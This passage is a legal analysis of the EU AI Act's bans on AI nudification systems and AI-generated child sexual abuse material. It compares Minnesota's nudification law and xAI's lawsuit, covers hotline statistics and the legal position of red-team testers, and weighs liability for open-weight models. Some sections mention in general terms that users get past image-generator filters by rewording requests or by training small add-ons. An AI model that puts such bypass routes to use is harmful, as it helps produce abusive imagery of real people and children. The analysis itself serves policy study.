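This follows the Charter's test, under which a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. According to the recital, the bans pass this test, but the Court of Justice could rule otherwise.

The reply is strongest on art. A painter can still use AI to generate nudes of invented people or of a model who has agreed, and a cartoonist can still draw the prime minister naked. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't affect artists who work in oils or with ordinary editing software. Artists lose only a narrow category, photorealistic AI nudes of real people who have not agreed, and the legislators regard these images as the harm itself. Satirists lose something, but they have many other ways to make the same point.

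The reply is weaker on overblocking, because recital 14 describes what the law requires of companies, while the objection concerns what nervous companies will do beyond that. The "reasonable and adequate" standard should reduce the pressure to overblock somewhat, but neither the article nor the recital penalises a provider for refusing lawful requests. Recital 14 does not cover identity checks, and recital 12 requires only that the collection of consent comply with the GDPR.

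### Minnesota's wider ban

The US state of Minnesota has a broader law, which forbids the owners of websites, apps and software from letting people use them to "nudify" a picture of an identifiable individual. Only one of 198 legislators voted against it, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $500,000, and victims can also sue for damages.

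| | EU, point (ba) | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts | Primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast |
| Sexual activity without nudity | Inside the ban | No separate rule |
| Audio | Inside the ban | Images and video only |
| Realism | The person must look or sound credible, whatever the setting | A reasonable person must believe that the body part is the individual's |
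| Consent | Takes the material out of the ban | Makes no difference |
| Skilled human work | No exemption | Exempts tools that need substantial skill from a human creator |

Minnesota's list is longer because the legislature took it from the state's sex crimes law, where it helps define unlawful touching. Including the inner thigh makes sense for touching, but in a law about pictures it covers many pictures of people in ordinary swimwear. The list doesn't limit "breast" to women, so a picture of a shirtless man can count.

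The law is also more specific about who is identifiable. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a person is identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them from the image, or if personal information appears with it. The exemption for skilled work applies where a human creator directs and controls the output (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*).

Minnesota's law is narrower in one respect. It applies only if a reasonable person would believe that the body part is the individual's, so an absurd setting may take a picture out of the ban. The picture of the nude presenter on the Moon might therefore be lawful in Minnesota but unlawful in the EU.

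xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Its central claim is that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution. The complaint called the definition of "intimate part" overly broad because it covers body parts that people routinely display in public, Fortune (2026) reported.

Minnesota did not deny that its law reaches swimwear. In its August memorandum, the state Attorney General's Office compared a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whose picture a tool has altered to show them in one. It argued that the law covers only the second picture because that person did not choose to appear that way. Making the second picture would normally be lawful under point (ba).

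xAI also objected that the law has no exceptions for political, artistic or medical images. It gave the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state had two answers. It argued that people could still make such a picture with software that takes human skill, and that parody is exempt anyway because no reasonable viewer would believe it. The answers sit awkwardly together. If parody is exempt, the satirist should not need different software. The second answer also fails for a parody realistic enough to fool people.

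On consent, the state argued that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. xAI also complained that the law holds a company liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces its rules. The state replied that xAI knew how much illegal material its tool produced and had failed to stop it. By its own count, xAI had made more than 70,000 reports in 2026 to the US clearing house for child-exploitation cases.

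Several of these objections are much weaker against the EU ban. Point (ba) leaves out ordinary swimwear, allows consensual images and lets providers of general systems show that their safeguards were adequate. The lack of an exception for satire is a problem for both bans. xAI's argument that a state has less reason to ban making an image than distributing it also works against the EU ban, which applies before anyone has shared anything. Minnesota answered that the injury to dignity happens when the tool makes the picture and shows it to the user. Recital 11 supports a similar answer, because it treats the systems that generate such material as a severe risk in themselves.

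The courts have not yet decided whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. Federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on 31 July and again on 4 September. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reported that Frank left the First Amendment question open and ruled only that xAI had not shown the irreparable harm required for a preliminary injunction, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. By then, the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Frank also refused to suspend the law during an appeal, according to Miller (2026) in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

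The federal appeals court for the region disagreed and on 2 October put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasoning, so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments, if any, persuaded the judges.

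## AI-generated child sexual abuse material

Point (bb) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, on the same conditions for providers and deployers as point (ba). It takes its two definitions of the material from *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the EU's criminal law on child sexual abuse, and adds an exception for cases where national law provides a "without right" defence. A company therefore has to read the directive to learn what its image generator must not produce, and the criminal law of each member state where it operates to learn whether it may test for that output.

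### The borrowed definitions

The directive uses the older term "child pornography" and defines a child as anyone under 18. Article 2(c) covers four kinds of material:

- material that visually depicts a child engaged in "real or simulated sexually explicit conduct"
- any depiction of a child's sexual organs "for primarily sexual purposes"
- either of these where the person only appears to be a child
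- realistic images of a child engaged in such conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes

The word "simulated" means that the act need not have taken place. If a system puts a real pupil's face and body into a sexual scene, the result qualifies.

The condition about sexual purposes excludes medical illustrations and a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath. It is harder to apply to an AI system, because the directive does not specify whether the provider's or the user's purpose counts. With a general image generator, the user's request will usually be the best evidence of purpose.

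The third kind of material originally concerned adult performers who looked younger. A generated figure has no date of birth, so people can judge only its apparent age. If the figure looks like a child, stating in the prompt that it is 22 does not make the image a picture of an adult.

The fourth kind covers wholly synthetic material, including a realistic image of an invented child. A cartoon of an invented child probably falls outside the definition, but the directive sets only minimum rules, so member states may go further in their own criminal law. It is less certain that a cartoon of a real child falls outside, because the first kind of material does not have to be realistic.

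Article 2(e) adds the "pornographic performance", a live exhibition of a child for an audience, in person or online, which includes a live stream that leaves no recording. Unlike Article 2(c), it mentions only a child, not a person who appears to be a child or a realistic image of a child. A live stream of an invented child is therefore not obviously a performance, but each frame is probably a realistic image under Article 2(c), so the gap should matter little.

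### How the ban differs from the one on intimate images

| | Point (ba) | Point (bb) |
|---|---|---|
| Person shown | An identifiable real person of any age | A child, real or invented, or someone who appears to be one |
| Consent | Takes the material out of the ban | Makes no difference |
| Realism | Always required | Required for invented children, less clearly for real ones |
| Nudity | Intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and female breasts | Sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes |
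| Sound without pictures | Inside the ban | Probably outside |
| Edits to existing material | Inside only if they increase exposure or change the sexual activity | No exclusion for minor edits |

A 17-year-old's consent makes no difference, even if she is above her country's age of sexual consent and asks for a nude image of herself. The directive defines that age separately, and its definition of child sexual abuse material does not depend on it. A provider that sells AI nudes to consenting adults must therefore establish its customers' ages as well as their identities.

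Under Article 5(7) of the directive, each member state may decide whether its criminal law applies to material showing a person who looks young but was in fact 18 or older. Article 5(8) gives states a similar choice about realistic images that someone makes and keeps solely for private use, if the maker used no other CSAM to produce them and there is no risk of them spreading. Point (bb) refers to the definitions in Article 2 but not to either option, so, read literally, it could prohibit an AI system in a country where it is not a crime to make the images the system produces. A company might argue that such a national exemption amounts to a "without right" defence, but the directive deals with that defence in a different paragraph.

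The rule on edits also applies to someone who uses AI only to sharpen an existing abuse picture, because this counts as manipulating CSAM. It applies equally to investigators who enhance the background of such a picture to work out where it was taken, so they need the exception.

The two bans overlap for real children, because point (ba) has no minimum age. A fake topless picture of an identifiable 15-year-old girl may not show "sexual organs" as the directive defines them, but point (ba) covers it. The same is true of a cloned recording of a real child. A realistic picture of a child in a swimsuit can fall outside both bans if it shows no sexually explicit conduct. The estimated 23,000 Grok pictures that appeared to depict children are therefore not a count of CSAM in the legal sense, since an unknown share may have shown only swimwear or underwear.

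### Why the ban includes invented children

The obvious objection to banning wholly synthetic material is that producing it need not harm anyone. In recital 11 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the legislators answered that systems producing CSAM risk "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children". They gave no evidence for this in the recital, and such effects are hard to measure.

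Much synthetic material involves real children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to have it removed, reported in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* that AI videos often include real and recognisable victims. Some of the models used to make synthetic images were also trained on real abuse images. Realistic fakes can take up investigators' time, because they have to find out whether a real child is in danger. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a statement by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, lists victim identification among the problems that the technology raises.

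The legislators did less to defend this ban against free-expression objections than they did for the ban on nudification systems. The limits they cite in recital 14, such as the requirements that a person be identifiable and not have consented, apply only to intimate material. For CSAM they rely mainly on the 2011 directive, under recital 46 of which such images "cannot be construed as the expression of an opinion". Few people will dispute that about a photograph of abuse, but a filmmaker or novelist who uses AI to depict abuse in order to condemn it might. Neither the ban nor the directive contains an exception for art.

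### The "without right" defence

The phrase "without right" comes from Article 5(1) of the directive, which requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and without right produces, possesses, supplies or views CSAM. The name of the defence is slightly misleading, because acting without right is part of the offence and the defence is that the person did have a right.

Recital 17 of the directive gives examples of when conduct involving child sexual abuse material may be lawful. Member states may provide a defence for conduct with "a medical, scientific or similar purpose". Authorities may possess the material to prosecute or investigate crime, and hotlines may handle it in order to report it.

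The 2026 regulation extends these ideas to AI in recital 13. It mentions two activities in particular. Authorities may legitimately generate or manipulate CSAM for criminal proceedings or to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Companies and others may also use a system for red-teaming and evaluation, to assess whether it complies with the ban. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, as a hostile user would, to find its weaknesses before someone else does.)

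Testers need this exception because point (bb) bans deployers from using a system for the purpose of generating CSAM. A tester who tries to make the system produce a forbidden picture has that immediate purpose, even if their ultimate aim is to prevent such pictures.

### Testing that is lawful in one country and criminal in another

The exception in the article applies only where the defence exists "under national law". The directive allows, but does not require, member states to create a defence for scientific or similar purposes. A state can therefore comply with EU law and still have no defence that covers a company's safety team.

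Recital 13 can be read in two ways. On the generous reading, people always have a right to test for compliance, so point (bb) never forbids it. On the strict reading, the recital only gives examples of what national defences may include, so a tester in a country without such a defence is not protected. The strict reading fits the article better, and under the *Nilsson* ruling a recital cannot override an article.

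Even under the generous reading, testers could still face criminal charges, because the AI Act's bans do not prevent prosecution under criminal law (recital 15). The directive requires a maximum prison sentence of at least three years for producing CSAM and at least one year for possessing it. Testers care much more about the risk of prison than about whether the AI Act also applies.

The problem is worse when testing crosses borders. Such a test might be lawful in the country where a company's safety team works but criminal in the country where its servers generate and store the pictures. Denmark took no part in the 2011 directive and is not bound by it, but the AI Act applies there as it does in the other 26 member states. The Act therefore applies the directive's definitions to Danish companies, while any defence depends on criminal law that Denmark never had to align with the directive.

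Neither the regulation nor INHOPE's statement identifies a member state whose law expressly permits this kind of testing. The clearer attempts to settle the question come from outside the EU. In November 2025, the British government announced a plan to designate AI developers and child-protection organisations that could test whether models can produce CSAM. The law firm CMS explained in *UK proposes new law to combat AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2025) that creating or possessing the material was then an offence in the UK regardless of intent. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), a group of experts would oversee the work, guard against leaks and support the researchers, who could find the testing distressing.

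The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but objected that it would leave testing voluntary. "To make a real difference for children, this cannot be optional," its policy manager Rani Govender told the BBC in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The EU's safeguards standard, by contrast, puts pressure on providers to show that their measures work but does not guarantee them a lawful way to test them directly.

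In the United States, Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from the stricter federal law, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress could stifle the onslaught of AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher quoted there, described red-teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limit. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would protect testers from prosecution if they meet set conditions.

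Developers without legal protection for direct testing use indirect methods. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, advises them in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* to stay within the law and to use "lawful content, behaviors and scenarios where direct testing is not possible". With image generation switched off, for example, a team can check whether a filter refuses a forbidden request. It can also measure how well a classifier estimates the age of people in ordinary photographs.

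Such tests reveal a good deal about the filters but can't fully establish what the model behind them would produce if a filter failed. Tech Policy Press notes that a model might still be able to generate CSAM even if abuse images were removed from its training data.

Companies also take a risk if they test too little. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) considers whether a company's chief executive, a researcher who publishes a model or a start-up developer could face charges for facilitating CSAM that users make. A cautious legal department may therefore advise against both testing a model and releasing it untested. National legislators could remove much of this difficulty by creating a defence that explicitly covers authorised testing and sets conditions for storing and deleting the output.

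### What the hotlines have counted

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That was 14% more than in 2024, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

The increase came from video. The IWF found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe class under UK law. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that another 1,020 were in the second most severe class.

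The number of still images seems to have fallen for a time while the number of videos rose. A 14% rise to 8,029 images and videos in 2025 implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. Without the videos, the 2025 total is about 4,600, roughly a third lower than in 2024. Either offenders switched from pictures to video or the analysts came across different sources, and the totals don't show which.

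In the first half of 2026 the number of stills rose sharply. The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in six months, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire*. The headline increase of 40% compares half a year with a whole one, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. But the low figure for 2025 makes the jump look steeper, and compared with 2024 the monthly rate had less than doubled. (The 4,512 is also slightly below the number left after subtracting the videos from the 2025 total, which suggests a small difference in counting.)

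InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, notes that the half-year figure covers only still images that meet the legal definition of CSAM. Most showed girls and children aged 7 to 13. Girls appeared in 98% of the images where analysts had recorded age and sex, and the IWF also found images of children under two.

All these figures count only material that analysts found and assessed. They exclude images that never leave an offender's computer, and they rise when analysts search more. Analysts can also fail to recognise AI images. They used to identify many by an overly polished look, but found in 2025 that this no longer worked, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true number of AI images among those they examined is therefore probably higher than the number reported.

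AI material is still a small part of the hotline's work. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of every kind in 2025, up from 291,730. A single report can cover many images, so dividing the AI total by this figure would not give a meaningful share.

British children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves record only what the children believed. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* states that, by the end of June, the service had acted on 268 reports of confirmed CSAM that involved suspected fakes. The service confirmed that the images were illegal, but not that someone had used AI to make them.

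These figures come from one British organisation applying British law, so they cannot serve as a baseline for the EU ban. INHOPE, which links 58 hotlines worldwide, could in principle supply a broader count, but its statement on the ban included no figures on AI-generated material.

### INHOPE's view of the new rule

INHOPE published the statement on 2 December, the day the ban began to apply. It called the rule "an important development" because it makes the companies that offer certain AI systems responsible, as well as the individuals who create or share the material. Because the rule is part of a regulation, it also applies in all 27 member states without national laws to implement it.

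According to INHOPE, the rule is not a blanket ban on generative AI or image generators. It does not automatically bind European countries outside the EU, although a foreign provider must comply if it offers a system on the EU market. The rule also does not remove material already online. Removal still depends on people reporting the material, analysts assessing it and hosting companies, often in another country, taking it down. INHOPE expects the rule's effect to depend on whether providers build adequate safeguards and whether national authorities check them.

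INHOPE is an association of hotlines, so it has an interest in stressing reporting and removal, but it is right about existing copies. Anyone who already has a suitable model on a home computer can also keep using it.

### The revised directive

The EU is also rewriting the criminal law from which point (bb) takes its definitions. On 22 June 2026, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a new directive. According to INHOPE, it addresses AI-generated CSAM, deepfakes, and AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce CSAM. It also contains new offences on sexual extortion, livestreamed abuse and grooming. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) adds that prosecutors will have longer to bring cases. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* mentions an explicit exemption for hotlines that victims call for help.

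The directive is not yet law. The EPP Group announced in *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* that Parliament's civil liberties committee was due to endorse the agreement in early November, but on 2 December INHOPE wrote that the text still required formal adoption. Member states will then have to write the new offences into their own criminal laws before anyone can be prosecuted under them.

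The new directive would fill a gap in the AI Act. Someone who adapts a downloaded model at home to produce CSAM, and neither offers it to others nor uses it professionally, is probably neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. A criminal offence of adapting a system could cover that person. The UK already has such an offence, and developing a model to make hyper-realistic CSAM there carries up to five years in prison, InternetUA reported. But a general image generator with poor safeguards is not "specifically designed or adapted" for abuse, so point (bb) remains the more useful rule for it.

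The private-use option in the 2011 directive was one of the points in dispute. In *No Loopholes*, the IWF urged legislators to reject any such exception for AI-generated material, arguing that it would hamper enforcement. It also noted that member states' laws on this material differ. The existing option may be narrower than it looks, since it applies only if the maker used no other CSAM to produce the image. A court could decide that an image from a model trained on real abuse images fails that condition, but a prosecutor would have to find out what the model was trained on.

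The revision could also change the scope of point (bb). When the EU replaces a directive, the new text usually provides that references to the old directive count as references to the new one. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, would have widened "realistic images" to include "reproductions or representations". It would also have added material in any form intended to give advice or instructions on how to abuse a child. If the adopted directive includes that addition and the usual rule on references, point (bb) would cover text as well as pictures, and even providers of chatbots that generate no images would have to prevent their systems from writing such instructions.

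## Which providers and users the ban binds

Read alone, points (ba) and (bb) would prohibit almost every capable image generator, since users can misuse nearly all of them. The legislators narrowed both bans in a separate paragraph, Article 5(1a). Under it, there are three routes to a breach, two for providers and one for deployers:

1. A provider offers a system whose intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material.
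2. A provider offers a system for which that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
3. A deployer uses a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the material.

An authority can work through these in order. It needs the second only if the system has some other purpose, such as general photo editing. The first two concern the provider and the third concerns the deployer, so either, both or neither can be in breach over a single picture.

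The ban probably binds a website that opened in 2024, even if it "placed" its system on the market before the ban existed. The AI Act's transitional rules spare some older systems, but they apply "without prejudice" to Article 5, so the prohibitions in that article have no such grace period.

### Systems built to produce the material

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, promotional and sales material, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. An authority will therefore start with what the provider has told its customers. An advertisement that shows a clothed woman beside a naked version of her is very clear evidence of intended purpose. A price list arranged by sexual act, or a button for undressing the person in a photograph, is nearly as clear.

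Providers will probably word their documents more carefully. A site could start calling itself a body editor and forbid pictures of other people in its terms of use, without changing the software. This tactic has some chance of working because the definition relies heavily on documents that the provider writes. But those documents include advertising as well as terms of use, and an authority can compare the two.

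How a system was made can also show its purpose. In their April policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted liability to depend on a system's functions, potential applications, objectives and training data. The adopted text mentions design, training and user-facing functions only under the second route, but an authority can still use the same evidence to prove intent. If a provider trained its model mainly to remove clothes from photographs, adding a disclaimer does not make the system a general image editor.

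A provider that hides its site's purpose will usually still breach the ban under the second route if the site has no safeguards.

### General systems that people can misuse

The second route is meant for chatbots, photo editors and general image generators. A system's ability to produce a forbidden picture is not enough for a breach, because an authority has to establish each part of the test. Under recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, video or audio.

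The output must first be reasonably foreseeable from the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". Since the Grok images, a company whose image editor accepts photographs of people can hardly argue that it did not foresee requests for nudes, though the maker of a tool that redesigns kitchens has a stronger argument. Fakes of private individuals are also much easier to foresee from a system that accepts uploaded photographs than from one that accepts only text and was not trained on images of them.

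The output must also be reproducible, which excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. Repeated trials are the obvious evidence. If a system produces a prohibited picture in 5% of attempts, an authority that sends the same kind of request 100 times should expect about five such pictures and has over a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If the system produces one only once in 10,000 attempts, the same test has about a 1% chance of finding any. But a popular service with that failure rate would still produce around 100 prohibited pictures if it received a million such requests. The article sets no rate at which an outcome becomes reproducible, so a provider whose system fails rarely but regularly can't be sure whether the output counts as reproducible.

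Testers can lawfully check how a system handles intimate images of adults by uploading a photograph of themselves, because their own consent takes the result out of the ban. If the system undresses them without checking who is in the picture, there is no reason to think it would treat a stranger's photograph differently. Testers have no equivalent method for CSAM, where consent makes no difference and whether they can test lawfully depends on national law.

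The third part of the test is that users can get the output without "significant technical modification". Rewording a request is not a technical modification, so a provider remains responsible if users can get past the filter with clever phrasing alone. Retraining the underlying model is much more likely to count as significant. The regulation defines neither "significant" nor "modification". That matters a great deal for models that anyone can download, but little for a website whose users can't modify the software.

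Finally, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards, which the next section covers. All these conditions must be met, so a provider is not in breach if it has good safeguards against a foreseeable problem, or if it has no safeguards but its system cannot produce the material.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how it reads these tests and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft complements the Commission's non-binding guidelines on the older prohibitions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines prohibited artificial intelligence AI practices defined AI Act*.

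### Professional users

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The quality of the system doesn't matter. Recital 12 mentions deployers who use a tool that never had safeguards, those who bypass the safeguards of a good one, and those who use a lawful system for this purpose. Prompts, uploaded photographs and a client's order would be evidence of purpose.

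Generating prohibited material by accident does not breach the ban. If a magazine's designer asks for a picture of a named actor on a beach and the system returns a nude, the magazine has not broken the ban. If the designer then sends the same request twenty more times, a claim of accident becomes hard to believe.

A deployer does not break the ban by using a poorly protected system for lawful work. A wedding photographer may brighten group portraits with an editor that has no safeguards against banned content, even if the editor's provider is in breach. Small businesses therefore do not have to audit every tool they use, but their money can keep such a provider in business until an authority intervenes.

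The ban's reach is less clear when an employee uses the firm's account to make a fake nude of a colleague for fun. Probably neither the firm nor the employee breaches the AI Act, because the firm had no such purpose and the employee was not doing the firm's work. The employer or the police may still act on other grounds.

### Someone who makes an image at home

Two provisions of the Act exclude private users. The definition of a deployer has an exception for them, and under Article 2(10) the obligations of deployers do not apply to natural persons who use AI in a "purely personal" and non-professional way. The third route covers only deployers, so a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour on his own laptop does not break the AI Act, though he may well be committing a crime under national law.

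The exclusion protects only the user. If he made the picture on a nudification site, the site's provider is still in breach by the first route.

Someone who makes fake nudes to order for payment is acting professionally, even if it is a sideline, so the exception for private use does not apply. Sharing is a harder case, because a man who posts a fake nude of his neighbour on a public forum earns nothing from it but has made it public. EU data protection law has a similar exception for "purely personal or household" activities. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer could not rely on it after publishing details about fellow parishioners on the open internet. An authority could argue by analogy that a publicly posted fake is no longer purely personal.

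The analogy is weak, though. The AI Act's exclusion covers non-professional activity, which includes posting a picture out of spite. The ban also concerns making the picture, which may have been done in private even if the picture was later posted.

Someone who builds a nudification system at home for their own use might, on a strict reading, be a provider, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Article 2(10) would not excuse them in that role, since it covers only deployers. But a provider must also put the system into service under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes an unnamed program on a home computer. A court would probably find that the ban does not bind this person either, and leave the matter to criminal law.

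### Providers outside the EU

Many nudification sites have no office in the EU, but the ban can still apply to them. Article 2(1)(a) of the amended Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", as reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

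A website probably doesn't fall under the ban just because people in the EU can see it. The EU's general rules on product checks treat an online offer as made in the EU if the seller directs its activities to a member state by any means. Prices in euros, a German version of the site or advertisements shown to users in Spain would be evidence of this. A site that makes a serious effort to block European visitors should be outside the ban, even if a few get through. Many sites are harder to classify because they are in English and charge in dollars but accept cards from anywhere.

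The Act also applies to providers and deployers abroad if the output of their system is used in the EU. This rule matters most for professional users. For example, if an advertising agency in New York made a fake sexual video of an Irish singer for a client in Dublin, the ban would apply even though the agency's computers were in the United States.

### App stores, hosts and model-sharing sites

An app store usually does not develop the apps it carries or offer them under its own name, so it is not their provider. At most it is a distributor, the Act's term for a business in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes a system available on the EU market. Article 5 prohibits placing the systems it covers on the market, putting them into service and using them. Placing a system on the market means supplying it there for the first time, and a distributor supplies it only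 after that. The Act gives distributors separate duties only for high-risk systems.

This leaves a gap where the ban would be useful, because app stores are often the main way users reach these apps, according to the European Commission. The Commission has therefore turned to the Digital Services Act, and on the day the ban began it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

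Companies that rent out servers are in much the same position. They supply computing power and have no say in the purpose of a customer's system. The AI Act also does not change the Digital Services Act's rules on when a host is liable for its customers' content.

Model-sharing sites, where people publish models for others to download, can be hosts or providers. A site that only stores its members' files is a host. If it also lets visitors generate pictures in the browser with models that members have uploaded, it offers a working AI system under its own name. That makes it a provider, and it needs safeguards that work for every model visitors can use there.

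### What the developer of an open-weight model owes

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run and alter it on their own computer. Releasing a system under a free and open-source licence does not exempt it from the ban. The AI Act exempts many systems released this way, but Article 2(12) withdraws the exemption from those that fall under Article 5.

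A developer may have a better defence in the difference between a model and a system. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that recital 97 of the AI Act distinguishes the two. A developer who publishes only a model's parameters has therefore probably not placed a system on the market, in which case Article 5 does not apply. The developer may still have the separate duties of a general-purpose AI model provider.

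Developers often release a model's parameters together with code that runs the model, a simple interface and sometimes a filter, and at some point the package becomes a system. The legislators evidently thought this could happen, because recital 12 of the 2026 regulation mentions "open-source releases" when it deals with providers' duties.

When a provider learns that users have bypassed a safeguard, it should take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and its "release and distribution strategy". A company that runs its model behind a website can update a filter for every user overnight. The developer of an open-weight system can publish a corrected version, withdraw the old download and warn users, but cannot change the copies they already have.

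The recital therefore seems to set a lower standard for open releases after a problem appears. It has no specific allowance of this kind for prevention, although preventive measures also need only be reasonable for the system concerned. Because developers cannot recall an open release, they have more reason to remove the danger before publishing it.

### How common altered models are

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, shows how extensively people modify AI models once they have them. It analysed the descriptions and other metadata of thousands of model variants on two popular sharing sites, and found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict particular real people. Of these, 96% targeted women, and most were on one of the two sites. The variants were available even though they broke the sites' terms of service.

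The figure of 35,000 is not a count of nudification tools, because a variant trained to reproduce a woman's face can also generate clothed images of her. The researchers report that many variants showed signs of being intended for non-consensual intimate images, but this doesn't establish what share did. The number of variants also differs from the number of women depicted, since a popular actor may have several. The count predates the ban and excludes variants that people made but did not publish.

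The most important finding for the ban is that the model variants take little work to make. Their makers typically train a small add-on to an existing model, and the training can require as few as 20 pictures of the person depicted and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

Whether this is a "significant technical modification" depends on whether "significant" refers to the change in the model or to the effort involved. If it refers to the change, this may qualify, because the add-on's maker has trained the model to do something it could not do before. The original developer would then not be responsible. If it refers to effort, fifteen minutes' work at home is hardly significant, and loading an add-on made by a stranger takes even less. The developer of a downloadable system would then have to expect such add-ons and guard against them as far as is reasonable.

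The article's wording favours the first reading, since it describes the modification as technical and does not mention time or skill, but the ban's purpose favours the second. The regulation does not settle which is right, and the developer of a widely used open-weight system would want to know before releasing the next version.

### When someone who alters a model becomes the provider

The AI Act has two rules on people who modify other people's AI, and neither fits the ban well. The first concerns general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines, under which someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. Fifteen minutes on a home computer is far less than a third of the computing power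 needed to train a large image model, so the makers of these variants do not become model providers under this rule.

The second rule is Article 25, under which someone who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can take over as provider. The Digital Omnibus amended it and spelled out how the first provider must help the new one. But Article 25 applies to high-risk systems, and nudification systems belong to a separate category, prohibited systems.

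The ordinary definition of a provider still applies, however small the change to someone else's model. A website operator that combines a downloaded model with a purchased add-on and an upload button is the provider of the resulting system. The one-third threshold does not affect this, because it determines who owes the duties for models, and Article 5 applies to systems.

The ban may not bind a hobbyist who uploads an altered model free of charge. The file alone may not count as a system. Even if it comes with an interface, placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, and putting one into service for others means supplying it to a deployer, which excludes people who use it privately at home. Read literally, the ban would then not cover the hobbyist, even if thousands of strangers use the model. A site that hosts the model is commercial if it has advertising or paid memberships,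 but the hobbyist does not necessarily share in its business.

### Who should answer for misuse by third parties

AlgorithmWatch argued against making developers liable for every misuse because, in its view, no safeguard is certain to hold. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann pointed out that users discuss new ways around safeguards in online forums. Because liability under the Act brings penalties, they wanted systems to stay legal if people can misuse them only with "considerable effort", and they wanted third parties who remove the protections to be held responsible for what they build.

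They were particularly worried about open-source developers, who give up control when they publish and might stop publishing if they could be fined for every misuse. They wanted legislators to consider extra protection for developers who take reasonable care. AlgorithmWatch made the more general point in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* that abuse by some people should not put all image generators under suspicion.

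The opposite view bases responsibility on who can prevent the harm. Before the negotiations with the Council, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament said in *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU* that companies whose systems can generate realistic images must take "all necessary measures to prevent their misuse" and should no longer be able to "turn a blind eye" to how people use their products. The third party who removes the safeguards is also often anonymous, abroad or penniless, so if only they are liable, a victim may be unable to hold anyone responsible. The developer, by contrast, is known, earns money or reputation from the release, and chose to make it irreversible.

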